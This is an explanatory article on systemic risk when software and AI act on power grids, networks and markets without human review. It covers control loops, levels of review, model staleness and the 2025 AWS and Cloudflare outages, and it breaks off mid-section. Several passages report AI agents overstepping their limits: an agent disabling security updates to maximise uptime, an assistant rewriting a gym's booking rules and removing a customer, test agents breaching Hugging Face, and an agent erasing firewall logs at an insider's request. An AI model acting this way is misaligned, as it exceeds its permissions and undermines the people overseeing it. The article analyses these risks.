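# Systemic risk from AI that acts on power grids, networks and financial markets without human review

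## Automatic control, human review and systemic failure

Automatic control is the use of software and machinery to keep a process in a desired state without a person directing each adjustment. Electric grids, internet networks and securities trading firms have relied on it for decades. Their software sets equipment, chooses routes or places orders many times a minute, and most of these actions take effect without anyone checking them first. This usually works well, and slower control would often be inadequate. The danger is that software acts on incorrect information about the world and the damage spreads from the equipment it controls to a whole grid, network or market.

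Engineers now build some of this software with AI, by training a model on past data or giving a task to a program built around a language model, instead of writing every rule themselves. Most of the recorded failures, however, come from the older, rule-based automation. Judging how much those failures reveal about AI requires knowing how a controller works, what counts as human review, and which kinds of failure are at issue.

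### The control loop

Nearly every automatic controller repeatedly measures a system, estimates its condition, decides on an action and acts. Each new measurement includes the effects of the controller's earlier actions. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in a paper on types and levels of automation, divide the work in almost the same way, into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each part to a different extent. In many control rooms, measurement and estimation are automatic, while a person still makes the larger decisions.

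The grid is the clearest example because it stores very little energy compared with what flows through it, so generators must supply what customers draw at every moment. Any gap changes the speed at which the generators turn, and with it the grid's frequency, which is normally 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America. *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), from NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, compares the frequency to the water level in a tank that pumps fill and customers drain, where the level must stay within very tight limits.

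Each area of the grid has an operator, called a balancing authority, whose software runs the loop. It typically reads the meters every two to six seconds: the frequency, the output of the generators, and the flow on the lines to neighbouring areas. From these readings it computes a single number in megawatts, the area control error (ACE). Leaving aside small corrections for faulty meters and clock drift, the formula is:

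ACE = (actual net outflow − scheduled net outflow) − 10 × B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

B is the area's "bias", a negative number in megawatts per tenth of a hertz that expresses how much the area must help to hold the common frequency. In an example from NERC, an area with a bias of −50 has bought 300 megawatts and is receiving 310, and the frequency is 60.01 hertz. The first term is −10 and the second is −5, so the ACE is −10 − (−5) = −5, which means the area should be generating 5 megawatts more. Automatic generation control software then signals power stations to adjust their output to reduce the error.

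Suppose the meter on the line to the neighbours reads 290 megawatts when the true figure is 310. The same arithmetic gives an ACE of +15. The software would signal power stations to reduce output in an area that is already short of power, even though every step of the calculation would be correct. An error of this size does little harm on a large grid, but the failures that matter here also occur when a working rule acts on a wrong estimate.

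In a data network, the control loop runs inside routers, the devices that forward traffic from one link to the next. Under common routing protocols, a router exchanges short messages with its neighbours at fixed intervals. When one neighbour's messages stop arriving, the software marks that link as down on its map of the network, which is the loop's estimate of the network's state. It then recalculates the best paths and rewrites the table that determines where each packet of data goes next. Rerouting traffic changes the load on the remaining links, which may alter what the routers measure next.

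A market-making firm, which continuously offers both to buy and to sell, also has a loop. Its software reads prices from the exchange and confirmations of the firm's own trades. It estimates what a share is worth and how many shares the firm holds, sets its buy and sell prices, and sends orders. If the confirmations arrive late, the estimate of the firm's holdings is wrong, and the software may keep buying shares the firm already has.

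### Four levels of review

Review means a person examines a proposed action and can stop it before it takes effect. Engineers have long graded automation by how much review it allows. The best-known scale goes back to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. A revised version in PetroWiki, an encyclopaedia of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, has eight levels, from a person doing everything except operating the machine to a computer doing everything autonomously. Four levels are enough for studying large failures.

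| Level | What happens before the action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Software recommends; a person decides and acts | Software predicts a generator fault and an engineer schedules the repair |
| Approval | Software prepares the action and waits until a person agrees | Software proposes a switching plan to restore power after an outage |
| Veto | Software announces the action and goes ahead unless a person objects in time | Software gives ten minutes' notice before it moves traffic to another data centre |
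| No prior look | Software acts; people learn of it afterwards, if at all | Automatic generation control adjusts a power station |

Approval and veto are neighbouring steps on the revised scale, but an action that needs approval stops if nobody responds, while one subject only to a veto goes ahead. Under veto, a distracted operator or a missed alert is therefore enough to remove the person from the decision. An unreviewed action is one that software carries out on a live system without a person approving it first. This includes an action that goes ahead because nobody was watching during the veto period.

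Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, classify oversight of critical infrastructure similarly, and they too treat the distinction between mandatory approval and supervision as the crucial one. But their supervised mode, "human on the loop", is broader than a veto because it includes a person who interrupts the system or takes back control once it is acting. Such intervention can limit damage, but it is not review, because the first action has already reached the equipment. In their fourth mode, people are "in command" and set the goals, the safety limits and the thresholds at which the software must hand a decision to a person. An organisation can do all this without anyone examining any individual action.

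A formal approval step may also provide less protection than it appears to. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) identifies a clear risk that people who approve a system's suggestions will at some point begin to rubber-stamp them. The level of review therefore describes the opportunity to stop an action, but is a poor guide to whether people have time to use that opportunity or use it well.

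Official advice leans towards human approval of AI actions. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation for tasks that people are too slow to perform, such as balancing load within milliseconds, provided that the design assures safety. The two positions are compatible as long as full automation remains an exception and safeguards other than human review provide the protection in those cases.

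### Systemic failure and contained loss

Systemic failure is the loss of a service across a whole system, or several systems, beyond the component where the fault began. Whether a failure is systemic depends on how far the loss spreads, regardless of its financial cost.

Automatic control routinely keeps faults on power grids from spreading. According to NERC, generators, some of them large, drop off the grid without warning every day. When one does, the grid's frequency dips. The spinning mass of the remaining generators gives up some of its energy, motors slow down and draw less power, and governors, which work on a generator much as cruise control works on a car, raise output within seconds. Customers normally notice nothing. The owner of the failed plant may face a heavy repair bill, but the loss is contained. Without governors, the same fault would cause frequency to keep falling until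 demand had shrunk to match what the remaining plants produce. NERC warns that frequency could fall so low that cascading outages or a complete frequency collapse would follow.

In financial markets, too, a failure can be contained or systemic. A trading firm whose software misprices shares can lose its entire capital in an afternoon. Even a loss that large is contained if other firms keep quoting and investors can still trade at sensible prices. It becomes systemic if the firm's orders push prices so far out of line that other firms withdraw and trading stops, or if the firm's unpaid debts bring down its lenders.

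Some cases fall in between. When grid frequency falls to a set value, relays can disconnect blocks of customers within seconds to protect the rest of the grid. Those customers lose power because of a fault that began far away, but the disconnection is deliberate and the system survives. Such an event is better classed as a contained loss that nearly became something worse. Failures can also spread beyond the system where they started. Sharma and Pursiainen point to electricity and communications as the sectors from which failures tend to escalate, because so many other services depend on them.

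### Three hazards that look alike

Suppose that a switch opens at a substation and a district loses power. Control software may have opened it because a faulty sensor showed an overload that did not exist. An intruder may have sent the command. Or an AI system instructed to reduce wear on equipment may have disconnected the district to do so. For the first few minutes, control room operators might see the same thing in each case, but each cause requires a different remedy.

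As in the faulty sensor case, the hazard here is that an authorised system acts on a wrong output while pursuing the goal its operators gave it, without anyone attacking it. The output may come from a model that was incorrect from the start or one that became stale when conditions changed. The natural defences are better data, tests against reality and hard limits on what the software may do.

Misuse by an attacker calls first for access control and security monitoring. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies wrote together, describes a program that installs security patches and has broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The program does both, erasing records that investigators would want.

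The remaining hazard is an AI system that pursues something its operators did not ask for. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a program told to maximise uptime that disables security updates because they cause restarts, a pattern known as specification gaming. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a small real case that came to light in August 2026. An AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's test agents in July 2026 is another example of this hazard.

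The categories overlap. An attacker who corrupts a model's training data causes wrong outputs, and an ambiguous instruction can be hard to tell from a wrong estimate. One scenario in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance combines two hazards. A small coordination flaw makes several AI programs replan repeatedly until computing resources run short. Some of them then produce invented results, which others accept as true. In this weakened state, one program selects a malicious tool that feeds harmful instructions back into the system. Everything before the malicious tool could happen without an attacker, so an organisation that has secured itself against intruders has dealt with only the last part of the chain.

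### Fixed rules, learned models and agents

Fixed-rule automation follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. CISA's examples include ladder logic, the step-by-step switching programs of industrial plants, and some of the safety systems that shut a plant down. The ACE formula is another example. A learned model gets its behaviour from data. Engineers choose the method and the examples, and training produces the link between input and output. A language-model agent combines a large language model with tools, memory and planning software so that it can act. As Reed and colleagues describe it, the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means.

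Much of what people know about failures of fixed-rule automation also applies to learned models. *Organising AI for safety* (Gazos, Kahn and colleagues, 2025) connects the two using two older theories of accidents. Charles Perrow, a sociologist, argued that accidents are to be expected in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that events follow one another too fast to leave much chance to intervene. Nancy Leveson, an engineer, holds that every controller, human or automatic, works from a "process model" of the thing it controls, and that accidents become more likely as this model diverges from the real process. Both arguments apply however the controller acquired its model, so a neural network that receives the false reading of 290 megawatts has the same wrong input as the formula.

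In the small local grids that Gazos and colleagues examine, several functions depend on the short-term demand forecast, so a bad forecast can disrupt all of them, whether an equation or a neural network produced it. Operators who rely on automation may also lose the skill to run equipment by hand, and CISA expects AI to add to this problem.

The older cases are a poor guide to diagnosing and repairing neural networks. After a fixed rule fails, an engineer can read it, find the condition that nobody foresaw and work out what the rule will do next time. A neural network has no such rule to read. According to Gazos and colleagues, these networks often fail to detect when a situation is beyond what they can handle. Retraining, the usual repair, can under some conditions erase some of what the model learned earlier.

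Gazos and colleagues question Perrow's assumption that automation always means tight coupling, because a good forecast gives operators and other controllers time to prepare. They expect this benefit to shrink or reverse when several learned components depend on one another. They reason from a review of research papers, and AI in such local grids then existed mainly in simulations and experiments, so their conclusions are predictions about design that have no operating record to support them.

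AI agents differ even more from older automatic systems such as relays and routers. Developers usually build some randomness into language models, as CISA notes, so the same request can produce different responses and one successful test proves less than it would for a fixed rule. Agents can also make more kinds of error. A demand forecaster can only err by giving a bad number, while an agent may issue any command that its permissions allow. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that agents may chain commands in sequences nobody anticipated and so turn a minor error into a major one. Speed, shared components and dependence on accurate information about the system matter for agents as they did for relays and routers, but nobody can list in advance every wrong action to guard against.

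## How much AI controls today in grids, networks and markets

In late 2026, AI on power grids mostly forecasts demand, looks for equipment about to fail and advises operators. It seldom operates equipment by itself. Financial firms similarly report that most of their AI agents recommend actions that people then carry out. In computer networks, learned models already act alone on individual requests, because each decision must be made within milliseconds.

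The evidence on how much AI controls today is uneven and comes largely from one national laboratory's review, a few surveys and companies' accounts of their own products. New York's utility regulators acknowledge they do not know how much AI the state's utilities use.

### Electricity

*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory white paper on electricity transmission and distribution, gives the broadest account. The most established use it describes is forecasting. Utilities were predicting demand long before they had neural networks, which can learn how past demand and weather together affect the next day's load.

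According to Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*, South Carolina's public utility Santee Cooper is adopting a Google weather model to improve its demand forecasts. These forecasts don't control grid equipment, but errors in them can be expensive. The utility's chief financial officer said that a one-degree temperature error can shift demand by about 100 megawatts. If that leaves the utility short on a freezing or very hot day, emergency power could cost it up to $100,000 an hour.

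Maintenance is another common use. Models predict transformer failures from sensor data, and the New York Power Authority uses AI on drone data to manage vegetation near its equipment. The result is usually a job for a repair crew, so someone has a chance to question the prediction before it affects the grid.

AI also advises control room staff. The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of that state's grid, is piloting an assistant called Genie. Operators there have traditionally read large numbers of outage reports themselves, often under time pressure. Genie picks out the important terms, matches them with sensor and weather data, and answers in ordinary language. The operators still make the decisions, but one who reads only Genie's summary will not notice what it left out.

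Closed-loop control, in which software runs the whole control loop without a person, is much rarer. Stewart and colleagues find that utilities are still cautious about fully autonomous grid optimisation because of the safety risk. Researchers have studied reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, for tasks such as running batteries and switching lines. A badly trained controller could push the grid past its limits. Engineers can first train a controller on a simulated grid, but that requires an accurate model of the real grid, which many utilities lack.

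The white paper's main example of closed-loop success is Entergy Louisiana, whose AI uses smart meter data to predict which local transformers are close to failing. The system has reportedly prevented 536 outages by automatically rerouting power and isolating problems. But the white paper does not distinguish between replacing a worn transformer, which takes a crew, and rerouting power, which may not need anyone's approval. Utilities also have older, fixed-rule switches that can reroute power around a fault. The figure is encouraging about reliability, but readers cannot tell from it how often a learned model operated a switch alone.

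AI control without human review is easier to find on the customer's side of the meter. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes software that continually adjusts heating and cooling in commercial buildings, and software that moves demand to cheaper hours, such as by delaying a washing machine until evening. No grid operator approves these actions. Each one is tiny, but their combined effect could matter more. Stewart and colleagues list synchronised responses that destabilise frequency or voltage among the risks of AI, and RAND raised a related concern about overall grid performance based on its simulations.

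Avathon, which sells AI to utilities, claims that the technology has moved from pilots to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that coordinate across the whole grid. In TechRadar's *AI vs. AI*, an executive of the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie writes that software can automatically adjust power generation when natural gas shipments are late. Neither names a grid where this happens. The white paper's catalogue of commercial products includes one for autonomous grid control, from Google and its sister project Tapestry, but the listing isn't evidence that a utility has given the product control of its protection settings.

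Emerald AI makes software that helps data centres reduce their power use when the grid is under strain. The company told Utility Dive that utilities "retain full dispatch authority" and that both sides agree in advance on limits such as the size of a reduction and the notice it requires. People therefore set the terms, but they may not examine each adjustment the software calculates.

### What utilities know about their own AI

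A utility may not have a full list of the AI it runs. Large utilities can build and test their own models, while smaller ones tend to buy products with AI built in, and some AI arrives in devices such as smart meters. Itron, a meter manufacturer, is adding Nvidia processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices, but that figure gives little indication of how many devices run a learned model or what those models are allowed to do.

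Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) found that as of August 2026 no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, and only Arizona's had opened a formal examination. In September, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses and their policies for governing them (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). The headline calls this an audit, but the work has only started. Until the utilities file, any percentage given for AI control of New York's grid would be a guess.

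An inventory of AI systems will not explain what a system did on a particular day. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, Wilden (2026) quotes an expert who believes most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why. This is one person's judgement, not a measured share, but Wilden also reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use.

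Reconstructing an automated decision is harder than keeping a list of commands. Investigators need the input data as they stood when the system acted, the version of the model, its output, and a record of what a person or another program did next. Suppose a faulty sensor reports an overloaded line, the software opens a switch, and the database later replaces the bad reading with a corrected one. The records would then show a healthy line and an action with no apparent cause. For an agent built on a language model, investigators also need the documents it retrieved and the commands it issued. Running the agent again may not reproduce what it did, because of the randomness in language models.

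There is also no standard test for whether an AI system is safe to connect to a grid, according to Stewart and colleagues. In August 2026, EPRI (2026), a non-profit energy research organisation, announced SAFERai.power, an initiative to develop a common approach. The planned work includes a risk framework that covers failure modes and levels of autonomy, templates for the evidence that suppliers and utilities should provide, and an open-source assessment tool. More than 25 founding members are contributing, including NERC, Microsoft, Nvidia, and several large utilities and grid operators. Agreed levels of autonomy would at least let regulators compare answers from different utilities. The announcement contains no figures on how much AI operates at each level today.

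### Networks and cloud services

Companies that carry and protect internet traffic have long had to decide automatically which requests to let through. In learned traffic scoring, a model uses features of a request, such as how often the sender has connected and whether its software behaves like a normal browser, to estimate how likely it is that the request came from an automated program. The system then compares this score with a threshold and allows the request, blocks it or requires further proof. People choose the threshold, but nobody reviews individual requests before the system acts. While one wrong score inconveniences one visitor, a fault in the model or its data can affect every site that relies on the model.

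Automatic remediation deals with faults inside the service. Monitoring software detects that a server has stopped responding, and another program restarts it or sends its traffic elsewhere. Much of this is ordinary automation that follows a rule such as "remove a server after three failed checks". Engineers can replace the rule with a model trained to detect unusual behaviour and leave the rest unchanged. Still nobody reviews the action, and the reason for it is harder to inspect.

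Language-model agents can also change configurations, the settings that control how routers and servers behave. An agent reads alerts and logs, proposes a cause for the problem and writes a new setting. An engineer must approve the change unless the agent has the credentials to apply it without review. Measuring how much these agents control therefore requires knowing their permissions as well as how many companies use them. It is unclear how many operators let agents apply changes without review.

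Southern California Edison, an electric utility, gave engineers in its network operations centre an advisory chatbot called Orca. It looks up the company's telecommunications manuals and device data to answer questions and help with faults, but the engineers make the changes. Stewart and colleagues, who describe Orca in a white paper, still call for strict validation of its answers because an error in technical guidance could have serious consequences.

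### Finance

Finance has better figures, at least in Britain, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) survey firms about AI every two years. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022. The 2026 survey found 86% among 196 respondents. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed between surveys, so some of the rise may not be real growth. Most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey.

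Using AI is very different from letting it make decisions. The Stack, a technology news site, reported the 2024 survey's figures on autonomy, and CIO Dive reported separate figures from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit. The percentages measure different things, which is why the results seem to contradict each other.

| Figures | Reported by | What they count | Use of agents | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
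| Bank of England and FCA, 2024 | The Stack | Individual uses of AI | No figure | 2% of uses decide fully autonomously |
| Bank of England and FCA, 2026 | Legal 500 | UK firms | 80% have deployed agents | 2% have agents with broad autonomy |
| Cloud Security Alliance, June 2026 | CIO Dive | Financial services firms | 62% have deployed agents | 93% of those firms give agents autonomy |

The two figures of 2% match by coincidence and do not show that autonomy stayed the same. The gap between 2% and 93% is probably due largely to the word "broad". An agent that files a document without asking has some autonomy, but few people would call it broad. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) is more useful on the question of unreviewed action. It reports that, even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to make high-impact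 decisions such as executing trades or initiating payments.

Participants at meetings the Bank of England hosted in late 2025 said that their firms' risk departments remained cautious about AI, which may delay its deployment (*Summary of AI roundtables*, 2026). The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators across the G20 countries, called in June 2026 for tighter safeguards on agentic AI, according to *Agents of Change, Indeed*, a newsletter by rationals.

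Two per cent of 105 firms is about two firms, and their effect on the market depends partly on their size, which the percentage doesn't show. AI use is concentrated, as the ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 62% of all the systems that firms rated as highly material, meaning that a failure would seriously affect the business or its customers. Outside suppliers provided 53% of these systems. Lewis Silkin adds that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding to oversee AI they had built themselves, but only 24% did so for AI they had bought. Like the utilities, many firms would have trouble explaining what a supplier's system had done.

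The figures for agents also leave out ordinary trading programs, which have placed orders without review for decades. These programs may use a learned model to estimate a share's value. A firm could therefore truthfully report that none of its agents executes trades, even if its programs trade every second on a model's output.

### When advice feeds an automatic program

The same thing happens on power grids. Suppose an engineer reads an AI demand forecast each morning and types it into the program that schedules power stations. A year later, the utility connects the two systems to save time. The model is the same, and an inventory would still list it as a forecasting tool, but its output now sets the schedule without anyone reviewing it.

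For example, the program might receive a forecast of 3,000 megawatts and schedule 3,150, leaving 150 spare. If the morning is two degrees colder than the forecast assumed, and each degree adds 100 megawatts, as at Santee Cooper, demand reaches 3,200 and the schedule is 50 short. Automatic generation control will detect the shortage and signal the running stations to produce more, but it cannot get power in time from a slow-starting station that nobody started earlier. The utility may then have to buy emergency power or use reserves it was keeping for a different fault.

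An operator who approves the final schedule provides some protection, but may not be able to tell from the schedule that the temperature forecast behind it is wrong. The level of review therefore depends on every step between the model and the equipment, and on whether a person at one of those steps can see the part that might be mistaken.

Mondaq reports that power generators also use AI to bid into electricity markets and to run their plants. For example, if a battery owner's model predicts a price of $30 per megawatt-hour at noon and $120 in the evening, a bidding program offers to buy at noon and sell in the evening. When the program submits those bids without a trader's approval, the price forecast in practice determines the order. Mistakes can affect more than the owner's profits, because a plant or battery that has sold at the wrong time may have nothing left to deliver when supplies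 are scarce.

Detection can lead to action even faster in wildfire monitoring. Stewart and colleagues describe systems in regions such as California that use sensors and AI models to monitor for abnormal conditions near power lines. When a model flags a high fire risk, the system can trigger a response such as cutting power to the line, so a wrong classification alone can disconnect customers. Inventories like New York's will reveal such cases only if utilities also record whether each output goes next to a person or a program.

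## Incorrect models and stale models

A demand forecast that is 6% too low causes the same trouble on a power grid whatever the reason for the error, but the fix depends on the reason. An incorrect model was already wrong for the conditions its builders had in mind, while a stale model was right until conditions changed. Retraining on recent data will usually improve a stale model, but it may reproduce the fault in an incorrect one, for instance if the fault lies in how engineers prepare the data.

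### Excess error

Statisticians score a model by its loss, a number that grows with the size of its mistakes, such as the percentage by which a forecast misses. The expected loss is the average over the cases the model is likely to meet at a given time. Even the best possible forecaster has some loss, because nobody can know when each household will switch on its oven. What counts against a model is its excess error:

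excess error at time t = expected loss of the model at t − lowest expected loss attainable at t

"Attainable" means attainable by any model that receives the same inputs. The excess error at release is the model's incorrectness. Its staleness is whatever has accumulated since:

staleness at time t = excess error at t − excess error at release

Staleness can be negative. If engineers mistakenly trained a forecaster on unusually hot summers, it would become more accurate as the climate warmed.

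The comparison with the attainable loss is necessary because outcomes may have become noisier. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) analyses a case in which the relation between inputs and outcome stays fixed while the random variation around it grows. With squared error as the loss, the extra noise adds the same amount to every model's average loss. Suppose a model's average squared error is 5 when the best attainable is 4. If noise raises the best attainable to 9, the model's error rises to 10. Its error has doubled, but its excess over the best attainable is still 1, so the model hasn't become stale.

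An engineer who saw only the doubling might discard the older data and retrain on the last few weeks, which would make matters worse, according to Brock and Nagler's analysis. The best prediction has not changed, so the older data are still relevant, and without them the model would have less to learn from.

Brock and Nagler also show that, in linear regression, the excess squared error caused by drift grows with the square of the distance the best predictor has moved, so doubling the distance quadruples the excess error. Slow drift therefore adds little error at first, and a test soon after release may detect almost none of it.

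Nobody can observe the lowest attainable loss directly, but engineers can approximate it by training a new model and comparing it with the old one on the same recent cases. Any fault in the new model will make the old one look better than it is. Staleness is also hard to notice while a model is running, because a model's confidence can stay high when conditions change.

### Changes in the inputs and changes in the relation

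Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in the relation between that data and the outcome the model predicts. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) calls the first virtual drift and the second real drift. For a model that forecasts electricity demand, a run of very cold nights is virtual drift. If households replace gas boilers with electric heat pumps, they use more electricity on an equally cold night than before, which is real drift.

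A model that fails because of predictable change is incorrect, not stale. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) uses the term drift only for changes that nobody could foresee, and treats seasonal change as something a model should learn. For example, a forecasting model that fails every January was already incorrect when its builders released it in October, even if it performed well then.

A change in the inputs can be harmless. Brock and Nagler show that if a linear model can represent the true relation, the best linear model stays the same when the inputs shift. But real models have often learned the relation over only part of the input range. A demand model trained on nights no colder than −5 °C may be badly wrong at −20 °C, even if households respond to cold as they always have.

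The formula classifies that failure as staleness, because such nights had almost no weight in the expected loss at release. But the model had the flaw from the start, and no test had exposed it. Whether the model should be called stale or incorrect depends on what its builders promised. If the utility asked for a model that works at −20 °C, the model was incorrect, and the tests at release should have included such nights.

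A model's error can rise because the mix of inputs changes or because the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives a formula that separates the two effects. Suppose a forecaster of electricity demand misses by 1% in ordinary hours and 5% in very cold ones. In its first winter, 5% of hours are very cold, so its average error is 1.2%. In a later winter, 25% are very cold, and the average rises to 2% with no change in how people use electricity. If heat pumps also push the error in very cold hours to 9%, the average reaches 3%. Of the total rise of 1.8 percentage points, 0.8 comes from the different mix of hours and 1.0 from the changed relation between temperature and demand. Engineers must still subtract any rise in the attainable loss before they attribute the remainder to staleness.

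The split helps them decide what to do next. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) measures the changed relation only on inputs common to both periods. If the new inputs barely overlap with the old ones, the existing data may be of little use, and someone has to collect more. However, drift and damage are only loosely linked. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) cautions that the link depends heavily on the type of model and the setting.

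*Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting* (2025) finds sudden, gradual and recurring changes in electricity demand in the Canadian province of Alberta. Pandemic lockdowns and wildfires changed demand suddenly, the spread of renewable energy changed it gradually, and conditions such as extreme cold recur. Monthly retraining may keep up with gradual changes, but after a sudden one it can leave a bad model in control for weeks. When an old condition returns, data from several years ago may be a better guide than last month's.

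### A forecaster that misses new loads

In an invented example, a grid carries 30 gigawatts (GW) on a winter evening. Its forecasting model is off by 1.5% on average, or 0.45 GW, and the operator keeps 1.4 GW of generation in reserve. Over the next year several data centres connect to the grid, though demand is held at 30 GW here to simplify the arithmetic. The model still bases its forecasts on earlier winters. Its average error grows to 6%, or 1.8 GW, and its forecasts are nearly always too low.

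Suppose the lowest achievable error was 1.2% at release and is 1.4% now, because the data centres are somewhat harder to predict than homes. The 6% then breaks down as follows.

| Part of the error | Share of demand | On a 30 GW grid |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest attainable error at release | 1.2% | 0.36 GW |
| Incorrectness at release | 0.3% | 0.09 GW |
| Rise in the lowest attainable error | 0.2% | 0.06 GW |
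| Staleness | 4.3% | 1.29 GW |
| Total | 6.0% | 1.80 GW |

When the forecast is 1.8 GW too low, the reserve falls 0.4 GW short, and the operator must buy emergency power or disconnect customers. A miss of 1.2 GW is already dangerous because it leaves only 0.2 GW to cover a power station breakdown, which is what the reserve is for. Keeping the model up to date would reduce the average miss to 0.51 GW, whereas perfecting it before release would have reduced the average miss by only 0.09 GW.

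Something similar happened in France in 2020. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, by Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), describes the forecasting models of EDF, the country's main electricity provider, where all three worked. The models add up the separate effects of temperature, time of year, day of the week and recent demand. Their error was usually about 1%, but it rose to around 5% in the first weeks of the lockdown, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand. Demand had fallen and weekdays had come to look like Saturdays, but the models still forecast ordinary weekdays. The risk was that too much generation would be scheduled, rather than too little as in the invented example.

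Obst and colleagues brought accuracy close to its earlier level by using models that adjust after each new observation. One of their methods uses a Kalman filter, which revises the weight of each effect based on the size of the latest forecast error. A model that reacts quickly to a real change may also react to chance variation in quiet periods. For their lockdown version, they gave the filter the date of the break so that it would allow much larger revisions then. They also used data from Italy, which had locked down about a week earlier. Both steps relied on people knowing that something had happened. The tests used measured temperatures, which kept errors in weather forecasts out of the comparison.

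When conditions change, a frozen model's error can rise slightly or severalfold. *AdaptLSTM* (2026) used records from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, to test a neural network that forecasts computing workloads. After a sudden change, the network's error rose by only 7.62% on one record, but on a more volatile record it nearly quadrupled, from 0.0329 to 0.1289.

### Staleness outside the model

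*Temporal Generalization* (2025) reports that even large language models such as GPT-4 and Gemini do worse on data from after their training, and that frequent retraining is too expensive to be practical. Retraining also doesn't help when the input data is out of date, or when software carries out a plan late or runs a safety check too long before acting.

A good model will give a bad answer if its input data is out of date. Grid operators can distinguish errors caused by bad inputs from errors caused by a bad model. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, reruns its current forecasting models with the weather that actually occurred and compares the results with actual demand. Using the actual weather removes the error in the weather forecast, so the remaining error comes from the model.

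The inputs to AI agents include stored copies of other data, such as caches, precomputed totals and search indexes, which can lag behind the original databases. *ChurnBench* (2026) examines agents that read from these copies and argues that the timing of refreshes matters more than the age of the copies. Agents also keep notes from earlier sessions, and *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) finds that agents can deteriorate as these notes change, even when the underlying model stays the same. Their replies may remain well written, which makes the decline hard to notice.

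Plans also become stale. Suppose a program works out at five o'clock how to take a power line out of service by moving its load to a neighbouring line. A backlog delays the switching until seven, when the neighbouring line is carrying more power, and the added load overloads it. Training a better model would not prevent this, because the plan was correct when it was made.

A safety check has the same weakness, because it establishes only that an action was safe at the time of the check. If software confirms at five that the neighbouring line has spare capacity, then waits two hours to act, the action may be dangerous even though the check was recorded as successful. An outage at Amazon in 2025 involved both a plan that was applied late and a check that was made too early.

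### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, runs a database called DynamoDB that many of its other services depend on. To reach the database, a program looks up its name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, which returns the addresses of machines that will answer. AWS constantly adds and replaces machines, so software updates the directory without anyone approving each change.

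AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two components that do this. The Planner monitors the machines that distribute traffic and regularly writes a new plan listing which ones to use. Three copies of the Enactor, in separate groups of data centres, apply these plans to the directory one name at a time. Before it starts, an Enactor checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied. AWS describes ordinary automation and mentions no learned model.

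Late on 19 October, Pacific time, events took this course:

1. One Enactor made its check, which its plan passed, and started work. It met unusually long delays and had to retry several names.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. Another Enactor took one of the newest and quickly applied it to every name.
3. This faster Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
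4. At the same time, the slow Enactor reached the main name for DynamoDB in Northern Virginia and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then, and it did not repeat it.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, and every address under that name disappeared.

From 11:48 p.m., programs that used this name could not find the database. The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair the system. Engineers traced the fault to DNS within 50 minutes and restored all the records by 2:25 a.m.

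The AWS service that starts new virtual servers has to check in with each physical machine every few minutes, and those checks needed DynamoDB. When the database returned, so many machines were waiting that checks timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system. Later that morning, working servers failed health checks because their network settings had not yet arrived, so software took them out of service. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* notes that some customers reported problems for up to 15 hours.

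Nothing in AWS's account suggests that the Planner's plans were wrong when it wrote them. The harm came from timing, so better plans would not have prevented it. An AI agent that reads the state of a network, spends ten minutes preparing a change and then applies it runs the same risk. The obvious remedy is to repeat the check just before applying the change. AWS disabled both components worldwide while it worked on a fix.

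### Cloudflare's outage of November 2025

On 18 November 2025, a month after Amazon's outage, a failure at Cloudflare involved a machine-learning model. Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites. Its Bot Management model scores requests for signs of automation, and customers can use the scores to block requests. The model uses a "feature file" that lists the traits to consider. Software generates a new file every five minutes and sends it to the whole network, because bot operators change their tactics quickly.

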